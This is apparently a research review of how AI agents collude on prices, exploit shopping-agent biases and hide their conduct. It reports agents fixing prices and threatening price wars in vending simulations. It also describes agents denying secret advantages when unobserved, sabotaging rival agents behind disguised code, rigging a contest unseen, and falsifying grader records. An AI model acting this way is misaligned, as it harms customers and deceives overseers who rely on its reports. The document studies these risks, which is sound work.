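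The write-up also reports no games without chat, so it is unclear whether the messages raised prices. Sellers might have asked for just as much without them, or they might have agreed on a minimum price and then undercut it.

The scores may also be too broad. In one variant, sellers could not message other sellers and buyers could not message other buyers, and some sellers and buyers made deals with each other. One seller offered to ask 40 if the buyer bid 64, so they would trade at 52. The o3 model scored this 9 out of 10, but a buyer and a seller who agree on a price are usually just making a sale. Such a deal may break the rules of a sealed auction, but it is not price-fixing between rivals. The experiment is good evidence that language models will propose price-fixing when they can talk, but much weaker evidence that they carry it out.

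### Two ways for trading programs to hold back

In financial markets, well-informed traders can collude by trading less. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $3 more than its current price, and every 100 shares they buy raise the price by $1. If they compete, each buys 100 shares and makes $100. If each buys only 75, the price rises less and each makes $112.50. But either could then make about $127 by cheating and buying about 113 shares.

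*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated this kind of market with Q-learning programs as the informed traders. The other participants were a market maker that set prices, "noise traders" who bought and sold at random, and investors who ignored news about the asset. The programs could not communicate, but they often earned more than they would have under competition.

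When there was little random trading and many investors ignored the news, the programs learned to punish one another for trading too much. They could not see one another's orders, but an unusually large price movement suggested that one of them had done so. They then all traded aggressively for a while, which reduced all their profits. Green and Porter described a similar scheme for cartels, in which a low price sets off the punishment because members can see the market price but not one another's output.

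In noisier markets, prices revealed too little for this to work, but the programs still held back from large orders because they shared a learning error. Random trading causes bigger gains and losses on large orders than on small ones. A program that loses money on a large order through bad luck tends to stop placing such orders, so it never gets the later results that would correct its estimate. After a lucky gain, it keeps placing them until its results average out. The programs therefore abandon large orders too readily, which Dou and colleagues call "over-pruning bias".

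*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper by one of the study's authors for a European Central Bank forum, calls the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Profits were high when there was little noise or a lot of it, but not in between.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement and, according to the study, there was none. The objection is weak for the first route, since economists call high profits collusive if punishment sustains them. It is much stronger for the second, where the programs make the same mistake but do not respond to one another.

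Learning took between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds of trading. At 1,000 rounds a second and six and a half hours of trading a day, that would take between six hours and more than eight years. Learning may take even longer in real markets, because the simulation revealed the asset's true value at the end of every round, while in real markets that can take months.

### Planning agents and price bubbles

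Those programs could only react to past results. Goldstein and his co-authors have since tested programs that plan ahead, and these learned to manipulate prices together. When good news made an asset more valuable, they bought it until its price rose above its new value. The rising price attracted "feedback traders", who buy because a price is rising, and the programs profited by selling as the price fell back. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) described the research for a general audience in October.

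This is harder than trading less. According to *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a program has an incentive to abandon the plan once the bubble is large, and if no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing a cheater. The programs overcame both problems without communicating, and they destabilised prices when feedback trading was strong. Better planning may therefore make new kinds of coordination possible, even in markets where simpler programs compete.

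### Does anyone punish cheating?

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly whether agents punish a cheater. They copied a running simulated market, along with the random events still to come, and forced one agent in the copy to cheat for a single round. Any consistent difference between its rival's behaviour in the copy and in the original had to be a response to the cheating.

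Tran and Yu applied the test to a trading market and to Calvano and colleagues' pricing game. Some of the agents ran on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model that they trained by rewarding profit. After training, they paired each agent with a copy of itself.

| Market and training partner | Profit relative to competition | Response to cheating | Did cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading, against copies of itself | 15% higher | None | Yes |
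| Pricing, against a rival that copied its last price | 50% higher | None | Yes |
| Pricing, against a rival that often undercut it | 49% higher | Matched the price cut | No, in four of nine training runs |

The trading agents had learned to order a quantity equal to the number their instructions gave as the asset's value. This happened to be about as profitable as a cartel in that market, but an agent trading alone did the same thing. The two kinds of pricing agent earned almost the same profits, but only one would have punished a cheater, so prices and profits alone cannot show whether a cartel would survive cheating.

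None of the trained language models discovered on its own that a price war would stop a rival from undercutting. They tried one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses per training run. Q-learning programs, which try every price, discovered this in 49 of 50 runs but needed 30 times as much experience. When Tran and Yu forced some price wars into the training, the language models learned to start them, mostly in situations like the forced ones.

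Language models without this training rarely punished anyone. As traders, they earned no more than they would have under competition. In the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished cheating, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. When Tran and Yu let traders running on another model send messages, the traders proposed acting together in about four in five messages, but they never threatened a cheater and did not respond when one cheated. This is a good reason not to treat the messages in the chat experiment as proof of a working cartel.

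In the test, Q-learning programs playing the pricing game cut their prices by more than the cheater had, and cheating lost money, which supports Calvano and colleagues. In trading, the programs did not respond to cheating at ordinary noise levels, as the over-pruning explanation predicts. With little noise they responded, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. This does not necessarily contradict Dou and colleagues, because their punishment scheme depends on many investors who ignore the news, and the basic trading market that Tran and Yu describe has no such investors.

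The trained models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and the test covered only brief cheating. More capable agents might learn to punish cheating with less practice.

### From simulations to live markets

Advertising auctions run often enough for bidding programs to learn quickly. Banchio and Skrzypacz estimate that the New York Times website alone sells more than 25 million advertising slots a day. But collusion is probably less likely on large platforms because they attract many bidders, most bidding software there spreads a budget over time, and Google already reveals the bid needed to win. The platform also sees every bid and has good reason to investigate falling bids, which usually reduce its revenue. A bigger concern is that competing advertisers often use the same bidding tools, some of which Google supplies, so a flaw in one tool could lower many bids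 at once.

Goldstein argues that simulations of financial trading are credible because programs, unlike human volunteers, do not know whether they are in a laboratory. But Dou and colleagues gave every simulated trader the same algorithm and settings, whereas real firms can enter with better software. If nobody punishes large orders, a newcomer can place them and take profit from the others. Dou and colleagues found that programs allowed to choose their own learning settings tended to settle on cruder ones, even though a single program could gain by upgrading. A new firm, however, has no reason to show the same restraint. Shared caution is therefore unlikely to last in heavily traded shares, but it might in assets that only a few firms follow closely.

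It would also be hard to detect. The programs leave no messages for regulators to find, and Goldstein notes that no available data show which traders use which algorithms. *'Artificial stupidity' made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission is developing AI tools to find anomalous trades. These tools might catch a coordinated bubble, but a program that buys 75 shares instead of 100 doesn't look unusual.

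Electricity auctions may suit lasting collusion better than share trading does. The same few generating companies often bid against one another every day, and a new competitor may need years to build a power station. Rawat cites a 2007 study by Tellidou and Bakirtzis in which tacit collusion arose in simulated electricity markets even under competitive conditions, though this is thin evidence about today's agents. Regulators have an advantage that they lack in share trading, because they can estimate a power station's fuel costs and compare them with its bids.

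## How do agents behave when they trade and talk in open marketplaces?

Agents have more choices in an open marketplace than in an auction, where they decide little besides how much to bid. In a marketplace, they can choose whom to deal with, ask questions, haggle and make side deals, often with agents whose owners they know nothing about.

### How many people use such agents

In 2025, ChatGPT's shopping features were available to over 700 million weekly users, and 250 million customers had used Amazon's AI shopping assistant, Rufus, according to company figures cited in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026). Many of these people probably wanted only advice, but some services, such as the AI search engine Perplexity, also let users buy products directly.

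Most such agents were built to deal with websites or people, not with other agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes several protocols, or shared technical rules, that could change this. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects an agent to tools such as a shop's stock database. Google's Agent2Agent lets agents message each other directly, even if different companies built them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which over 60 organisations helped develop, uses cryptographically signed "mandates" for payments that an agent starts. Agent2Agent matters most for collusion because rival sellers' agents could use it to message each other, just as a buyer's agent could use it to question a seller's agent.

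### A market where the first offer wins

Magentic Marketplace is a simulated market that Microsoft built to study what happens when agents represent both buyers and sellers. In its larger version, 100 customers and 300 businesses each had their own agent, and the customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched, asked businesses about prices and amenities, received offers and paid for one.

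When the search showed only the top three matches, the best models came close to the ideal outcome, in which every customer gets the cheapest business that meets all their needs. With 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4 per cent for GPT-4o and by 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. When Bansal and colleagues tested this with three identical businesses, customers' agents chose the first offer 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. Businesses that replied first had a 10- to 30-fold advantage in most cases.

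This could weaken price competition without any collusion. A seller cuts its price to win customers, but a cheaper offer that arrives second will rarely win, so sellers would do better to invest in faster replies. An investigator who found high prices in such a market would need to check whether buyers' agents were comparing offers before suspecting the sellers of collusion.

The experiment did not test for collusion and was poorly suited to doing so, because the businesses' agents mainly answered customers who approached them and no agent learned from earlier rounds. Sellers therefore had no chance to discover that price cuts provoke retaliation.

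### Real goods, unequal agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which AI agents traded employees' real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee then got an agent and a $100 budget. The agents posted offers and haggled on the company's Slack without checking back with the employees. They agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

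Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, only one of which counted. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. People with Opus made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For items that sold more than once across the four versions, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

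People with Haiku, the weaker agent, did not seem to notice that it had bargained badly. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in another, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. If people cannot tell that their own agent bargained badly, they are unlikely to notice that several sellers' agents have agreed to charge them a few dollars more, so customer complaints would be a weak early warning.

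Anthropic reports no coordination against owners. The agents had little reason to coordinate, since most people were selling different second-hand items and Anthropic did not set out to make trading competitive. One exchange hints that agents might give better terms to those they recognise as copies of their own model, though the experiment did not test for this. An agent bought 19 ping-pong balls as a gift for itself, with its owner's permission, and the seller's agent was delighted that they were going to "a fellow Claude". The price was only $3, and one friendly sale does not show that the seller's agent neglected its owner's interests.

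### Cartels among simulated vending machines

Agents have colluded repeatedly in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs. Each agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and tries to end with as much money as possible. The machines are in the same place, so they compete for customers. The agents can email one another, trade goods and send money. They know the others are AI systems, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs each machine, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed.

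In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. The model recruited all three competitors, according to the website Claude World. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a round in which Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. This collusion was explicit, because the agents agreed on prices in writing, and also emergent, if the agents' only aim was to make money.

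The agreements did not always hold. In a July round, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. TechCrunch, as quoted by Reece (2026), reported that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and, once the others agreed, cut its own price to $2.14.

A machine in the Arena can earn much more by slightly undercutting its rivals, because customers almost always choose the cheapest option. If three machines share 300 customers equally at $2.15, each earns $0.65 on 100 sales, or $65. A machine that charges $2.14 could win nearly all 300 customers and earn up to $192. According to TechFeed, Sol finished that round with about $7,400, compared with about $7,000 for Opus 5 and about $3,200 for Kimi K3. One round is not enough to tell whether the betrayal put Sol ahead.

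Other agents did try to enforce their agreements. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 often threatened a price war against agents that departed from the agreed price. In one message it warned that it and an ally had "far deeper reserves" and asked the other seller to restore its prices. The small trading agents that Tran and Yu studied often proposed acting together but never made such threats. More capable models may be better at running a cartel, though an agent that threatens a price war by email might not start one.

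### Can developers train this behaviour away?

Anthropic thinks the misconduct came partly from training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting other agents that try to exploit it. According to its *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, the company left this training out after finding that it had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour.

Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but made less money. In Vending-Bench 2, the version with a single vending machine, it ended with $2,992 at its highest reasoning setting, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers and accepted prices about twice as high. Missing training may not explain the whole difference, because Opus 4.8 ended with $5,787 at a lower reasoning setting. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the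 model's working memory and made it forget more.

The training that Anthropic removed may well have made cartels more common, but it was not their only cause. After the removal, Andon Labs found no more of the earlier deception or power-seeking, but Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models. In one run it considered whether it might be reported for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed it, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent, later noting that "the collusion held perfectly". Anderson's statement that the lies, cartels and threats "disappeared" once the training was removed is therefore too strong.

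Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude, apparently to avoid punishment. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused because, it said, ethics mattered more than short-term gains. An agent that refuses only when it expects to be caught may be more likely to collude in a market that nobody monitors.

Andon Labs saw deceptive negotiation return in Fable 5, which also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refunds. Developers face a tradeoff because customers will want agents that bargain well and don't fall for scams. In the system card, Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business skills without the misconduct.

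It is unclear how far these results apply to real shops. Opus 4.8 often identified its setting as a simulation, and it cited the simulation's rules to justify fixing prices. The published accounts are mostly striking examples, with few counts and no comparison with a competitive benchmark. They do show that advanced models will propose price-fixing without being asked, as also happened in Anthropic's own pricing game. A live marketplace where sellers' agents can freely email one another would be a likely place for this to happen again.

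### A platform and its sellers can exploit the same weakness

Sellers may not need to coordinate with one another to harm customers. Affonso describes "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and the sellers on it separately learn to exploit the same flaw in shopping agents. The platform controls the order in which products appear, so if agents favour products near the top of a list, it can profit by selling the top places. Each seller controls its product descriptions and can profit by filling them with phrases that sway the agents.

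In Affonso's model, a shopping agent gives each product a score, and the chance of a purchase rises steeply with that score. Quality and price have little effect on the score, while the top place in a list of six adds 1.30 points. Suppose a good product is worth $90 to the customer and costs $49, a gain of $41, and a poor one is worth $30 and costs $34, a loss of $4. One of them is at the top of the list and the other is fifth, where it gets no bonus.

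If the poor product's seller pays for the top place, a "Sponsored" label takes away 0.35 points. A manipulative description adds 1.00 point at the top, but is assumed to add only 0.30 in fifth place, because agents pay less attention there. Affonso's formula then gives these results for a customer whose agent chooses between the two:

| What the platform and the poor product's seller do | Chance of buying the good product | Customer's average gain |
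|---|---|---|
| Rank by quality, honest description | 79% | $31.70 |
| Rank by quality, manipulative description | 74% | $29.30 |
| Rank by payment, honest description | 29% | $9.00 |
| Rank by payment, manipulative description | 13% | $1.80 |

The manipulative description alone costs the customer about $2, and the paid ranking alone costs about $23. Together they cost about $30, because the description works best at the top of the list.

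Affonso simulated a fuller version, in which a platform and six sellers used Q-learning to find their most profitable tactics. Customers' average gain fell by 37 per cent when all of them learned and by 27 per cent when only the platform did. When only the sellers learned, it rose by nearly 10 per cent, because sellers of better products were able to put more effort into their descriptions. The sellers' tactics harmed customers only when the platform ranked products entirely by payment, and were harmless even when payment had two-thirds of the weight. A platform therefore has a great deal of control over whether sellers' tactics harm customers.

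The result depends on agents favouring the top of the list. When Affonso removed the agents' biases, nearly all of the extra harm from combining the two tactics disappeared. The evidence that agents favour the top is mixed. Affonso cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose products from the top half of a listing 77 per cent of the time, but in Magentic Marketplace the leading models chose about equally among three identical businesses wherever they appeared in the search results. Platforms might also exploit the first-offer bias, for example by delivering paying sellers' offers sooner.

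"Collusion" may be the wrong word for this. Affonso argues that the platform and the sellers do not respond to one another, and if so, they are only exploiting the same flaw. In the simulation, however, each program could see the recent average levels of manipulation and payment, so it could adjust to what the others were doing. This kind of harm could spread more easily than price-fixing because neither side gains by abandoning its tactic, so nobody has to punish cheating.

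### Moltbook and the problem of human authors

Agents with different owners also interact outside marketplaces. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and quickly became famous for posts where agents appeared to found a religion or propose private channels that humans could not read. These posts would have been early evidence that agents wanted to conceal things from humans if agents had written them on their own initiative.

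People were behind much of this activity. The security company Wiz gained access to Moltbook's exposed database in February 2026 and found about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents. The site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI system, so a person could post as one. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to separate autonomous activity from human influence. Agents left to themselves tended to post at regular intervals, and human prompting disrupted the pattern. Li could not trace any of the viral episodes in the study to a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts wrote roughly a third of all the comments.

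Some agents on Moltbook posted without prompting, and they could read and answer one another's messages. But a public post proposing a secret channel is weak evidence of concealment unless investigators can see the agent's instructions and confirm that it later used the channel.

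## When do agents hide what they are doing?

The Moltbook posts that proposed secret channels caused alarm partly because AI agents had invented unreadable codes before. Those codes came from training experiments, and most had nothing to do with secrecy.

### How two learners invent a code

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, trained pairs of small neural networks on a signalling game. Both networks see the same two photographs, say of a cat and a car, but only the sender knows which one is the target. It sends one symbol from a list of 10 or 100 that mean nothing at the start. The receiver then picks a photograph. Both networks score 1 if it picks the target and 0 otherwise.

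At first the sender chooses symbols at random and the receiver guesses. If the sender uses symbol 7 for the cat and the receiver happens to pick the cat, both score, and training makes both choices slightly more likely. After enough lucky matches, the symbols carry information. By the end of training, the pairs succeeded 99 to 100 per cent of the time.

The codes could be hard for people to read. Some senders used only two symbols for photographs of 463 kinds of object. Lazaridou and colleagues thought the symbols roughly meant "living" and "not living", but that can't be the whole code, because it would not distinguish a cat from a dog and the agents almost never failed. The code became easier to read when the researchers also trained the sender to name objects. People shown one of its words and two unfamiliar photographs picked the right photograph 68 per cent of the time, compared with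 50 per cent for guessing.

Such codes depend on both agents gaining from them. In Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues' *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), two agents divided up peppers, cherries and strawberries without knowing what each item was worth to the other. Agents trained only for their own score reached 75 per cent of the best joint score when they could exchange meaningless symbols, and 77 per cent when they could not communicate. Agents that shared the total score reached 99 per cent with symbols and 95 per cent without. Lazaridou and Baroni's *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes a similar failure among self-interested agents in other games.

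Rival sellers' agents are therefore unlikely to invent a code from nothing. This is only partly reassuring, because language-model agents already share a language. Cao and colleagues also suspect that their selfish agents failed partly because they had no memory of earlier games, so lying had no later consequences. Competing sellers meet repeatedly, so lying to each other could have consequences for them.

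### The Facebook bots that drifted from English

The most famous invented code came from a negotiation experiment at Facebook. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained agents on 5,808 conversations in which people haggled over books, hats and balls. The agents then practised on their own and earned rewards for good deals. When both agents in a pair kept learning, their messages drifted away from English. Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026) gives the example "i i can i i i everything else", which meant the agent would take three items and leave the rest.

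Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that Facebook had neither panicked nor shut the bots down, contrary to newspaper reports. The researchers wanted bots that could talk to people, so they stopped those runs and began rewarding correct English. In the published experiments, they also let only one agent in each pair learn.

The same agents learned to deceive in plain English. Some pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could later give it up as a "compromise". Whether people can read a message therefore doesn't show whether it is deceptive.

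Kahn argues that the Moltbook posts and the Facebook bots' code had different causes. The Facebook bots drifted into code because training rewarded them only for the deal. The Moltbook agents no longer learned from their actions, so a request for a private channel was more likely an imitation of science fiction or of people asking to continue a chat in private. This argument does not apply to models still in training, such as those at OpenAI, whose training reinforced a rare habit of improvising channels.

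### Short codes and secret codes

Language models can already describe most things in English, so they have less need to invent words. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, tested when they still do. One agent described one of ten images, and another had to find it from the description. When limited to one word, GPT-4o invented 64 per cent of its words for pictures of geometric shapes and 14 per cent of its words for ordinary photographs. With a limit of two words, it invented almost none. The Qwen model never invented any.

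Carmeli and colleagues then told GPT-4o to devise a concise code. With descriptions of about ten characters, the receiver identified flags 89 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent in ordinary English. A receiver that did not know about the code did 30 to 40 percentage points worse on the geometric shapes. Asking for concise messages was enough to make them hard for an outsider to follow, even though nobody had asked for secrecy in this test.

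When instructions asked for secrecy, agents devised codes that an uninformed observer struggled to read. Copies of the same model could often understand each other without agreeing on a code first. These results show that agents can hide their messages when told to, but not that they tend to do so on their own.

An operator who cannot read agents' messages is equally uninformed whether the agents use a code for brevity or secrecy, but they should respond differently when conditions change. Agents that use a code only for brevity should switch to ordinary language once they have room to write more or are rewarded for using plain English, as happened at Facebook. If agents are hiding something, what they write should depend on who can check it.

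### What agents do with numbers

*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that could send each other only numbers. Pairs of agents running on one of four models played classic two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Before choosing a move, each agent sent ten numbers. The instructions didn't assign the numbers a meaning or offer a reward for agreeing on a meaning.

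In single-round games, the agents still settled on a few numbers, with the five most common making up between 65 and 100 per cent of everything sent, depending on the model and the game. Most of these numbers came from the game's scores. In one game, each agent earned 3 if both cooperated, and an agent that exploited a cooperative partner earned 5. In the most common exchange between GPT-4o agents, the one told to be cooperative sent a row of 3s and the one told to be selfish sent a row of 5s.

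A person could guess what these numbers refer to, but the numbers did not work as promises. In another game, the cooperative agent cooperated after nine of the 18 most common exchanges.

The numbers did seem to affect the agents that received them. In single-round games, Buscemi and colleagues could test 60 combinations of model, game and personality, and an agent's choice was linked to the numbers it received in 21 of them. Chance alone would produce about three such links. When a computer program supplied random numbers instead, there were no links in 53 combinations. Surprisingly, there were links in 23 of 57 combinations when agents had been asked only for a random sequence. In ten-round games, links remained common for numbers sent as messages (29 of 69 combinations) but became rarer when agents had been asked for random numbers (12 of 63).

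The agents did not coordinate reliably. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, selfish Claude Haiku 4.5 agents cooperated 2 per cent of the time when they could write English and 53 per cent when they could send only decimal numbers. English increased cooperation among selfish GPT-4o agents, but numbers did not.

Buscemi and colleagues called the signals "covert communication" in a January draft and "instructed signalling" by October. The later term is more accurate, since the agents sent numbers only because they had to. The experiment shows that agents can still influence one another when they cannot use words, but not that they would start signalling unprompted.

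### Accepting a secret advantage, then denying it

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would choose secrecy when free to refuse it. In a four-player bluffing game and a game about sharing a polluted orchard, they offered an agent either a secret channel to one other player or secret strategic hints for both of them. The offer described the advantage as unfair to the other players. The advantage took effect only if the chosen partner also agreed.

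Ten of twelve models accepted both the channel and the hints at least 98 per cent of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused when the offer mentioned unfairness. When it didn't, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49 per cent of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58 per cent of the time and the hints 90 per cent. When the offer raised ethical concerns, acceptance among the larger models fell to 16 per cent or less.

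Agents given a secret channel used it. In a bluffing game where a player can challenge the previous player's claim about its cards, small models with a secret channel agreed not to challenge their partners. Their challenge rate fell from 98 to 31 per cent, and their scores rose from about 10 to 32 points a game.

Zeng and Rudzicz then tested newer models in the bluffing game. They asked agents that had accepted a neutrally worded offer whether they had accepted it. Sometimes the agents knew that the observer could check the record, and sometimes the observer would see only their answer.

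| Model | Accepted channel / hints described as unfair | Accepted channel / hints described neutrally | Denied accepting when the observer could not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% / 68% | 100% / 100% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% / 28% | 100% / 100% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% / 0% | 100% / 56% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 0% |

Across the four models, agents falsely denied accepting the secret tool in 70 of 228 cases when the observer could not check the record, and in 2 of 228 when it could. In most of these cases, the agent also kept the tool. This fits concealment, since the agents' answers changed with whether the observer could check. Threatening to deduct points for having accepted the tool made no consistent difference.

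Sonnet 5 made 50 of the 72 denials. It also often denied accepting tools that were fair and open to everyone, so it may not have been hiding collusion in particular. The two OpenAI models denied accepting secret tools but never fair ones, though there were only 13 fair-tool cases. The bluffing game may also have encouraged lying, because an agent could treat a question about its conduct as part of the game.

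### Sabotage between agents with incompatible goals

Concealment can also arise when agents are in conflict. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same job of rewriting a program on a shared machine, but told each to use a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, for up to four hours per run, and says behaviour it had seen in real use inspired it.

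Whichever model they ran on, agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs and locked one another out, and some disguised their own malicious code as another agent's work or as routine maintenance. The disguises were meant to fool the other agents, but they would also have misled a person investigating what had gone wrong.

Most runs with the older models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent had locked out the others first. In many of the truces, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", referring to a disguised background program.

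Agents can still hide what they are doing after they agree to a truce. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest to decide which language to keep. One agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own language, and reminded itself not to be seen doing so. The losing agents then gave up on their original instructions, although no human had decided which language to keep.

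### What makes concealment more likely

The most serious cases involve a reward that honest work cannot earn. OpenAI's agents cheated mainly on tasks they had never solved. In Anthropic's test, the program could end up in only one language, so at least two of the three agents would fail unless they got rid of the others' work.

A grader gives agents an added reason to hide cheating, which is why OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their records. In the bluffing game, the penalty had little consistent effect on denials, which suggests that the most important factor is whether the agent expects its account to be checked.

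A secret channel lets several agents hide something together, but only if they are willing to use it. GPT-4.1 accepted every secret channel that Zeng and Rudzicz offered, yet only 30 per cent of its alliances took effect, mostly because it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a partner and Claude refused. A group of identical agents that all accept such offers would not be protected by refusals like Claude's.

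Pressure for short messages is probably the most common of these conditions, because AI companies usually charge by the amount of text. This pressure can make agents' messages unreadable, but the experiments provide no evidence that it makes agents deliberately hide anything.

No experiment has varied all these conditions together, so the rates cannot be combined into a single probability. The rates do suggest that concealment and price collusion will appear in different deployments. An agent can earn more by openly keeping its prices high, with no failed task to cover up or record to falsify.

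## Which settings are most likely to come first?

A forecast of the first known case needs to estimate both how often agents in each setting collude or conceal something and how likely someone is to discover a case and publish it. Both estimates are needed because the setting where agents collude most often may not be where someone first discovers it.

### A formula for the first known case

Suppose agents in one setting produce *r* cases a year on average, and someone discovers and publishes each case with probability *d*. The setting then yields *r* × *d* known cases a year. Its chance of supplying the first known case is its share of the total:

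chance of coming first = (*r* × *d* for that setting) ÷ (sum of *r* × *d* over all settings)

Here is the calculation for three invented settings:

| Setting | Cases a year (*r*) | Chance of publication (*d*) | Known cases a year | Chance of coming first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 67% |
| B | 4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 13% |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 20% |

Setting B has the most cases but is the least likely to come first. Setting C has an eighth as many, but most of them become public.

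The chance that at least one case becomes known by a deadline is 1 − e^(−total × years), where the total is the expected number of known cases a year. If the total is 1.5, the chance is 78 per cent in the first year.

The formula assumes that cases occur independently, that the rates stay constant and that publication is immediate. All three assumptions are probably false for AI agents. Anderson argues that when one copy of a model misbehaves in a particular situation, other copies are likely to do the same. Cases would then arrive in clusters. One published case also makes people look for others, and the number of cases should grow as more businesses use agents.

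Publication delays can change which setting's case becomes known first. Suppose cases from setting A take a year to publish, while those from B and C become public at once. A can come first only if B and C produce no known case during that year. The probability of that is e^(−0.5), or 61 per cent. A's chance of coming first therefore falls from 67 to 40 per cent, and C's rises from 20 to 36 per cent.

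### Rating seven settings

The ratings below are judgements. "Human attention" means how closely people watch the agents. Closer attention tends to make misconduct rarer but easier to discover, so it can move a setting up or down the order.

| Setting | Reward for coordinating | Channel | Similarity of agents | Repetition | Human attention | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories' internal fleets | High if honest work cannot succeed | Strong | High | High | Medium | High |
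| Shared pricing software | High | Medium | High | High | Low | Medium |
| Marketplace sellers with language-model pricing | High | Medium | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Shopping and negotiating agents | Medium | Strong | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Procurement bidding | High | Weak | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Trading | Medium | Weak | Unknown | Very high | Medium | Low |
| One firm's own workflow agents | Low | Strong | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

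The ratings for laboratories are based mainly on the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks and a shared place to write. A laboratory can also record everything its agents write, and an outside victim such as Hugging Face may notice an attack even if the laboratory does not.

Customers of the same pricing software supplier use similar software by default. The supplier also holds many competitors' prices and settings, which a researcher or a court can request. Musolff's study of Amazon sellers relied on data from such a supplier.

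Sellers that choose their agents separately may still end up with similar ones. *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), by France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 per cent of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. If four competing sellers each picked an agent at random in proportion to market share, there would be at least an 83 per cent chance that two or more picked the same company's agent. However, sellers may choose differently from other users, and one company's models can differ.

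Repeated interaction between pricing programs is already normal in online marketplaces. *Institutional AI* cites evidence that repricing programs are so widespread on Amazon that much of the competition there is between bots. But if several sellers' agents colluded, no seller would have the full record. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between different organisations' agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach.

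Negotiating agents can write to one another, which makes explicit collusion easier, but tacit collusion may be harder for them. *Pricing algorithms* (2018), a paper by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, notes that if each customer gets a personal price, competitors struggle to see when one of them has undercut the rest. Privately negotiated prices create the same problem.

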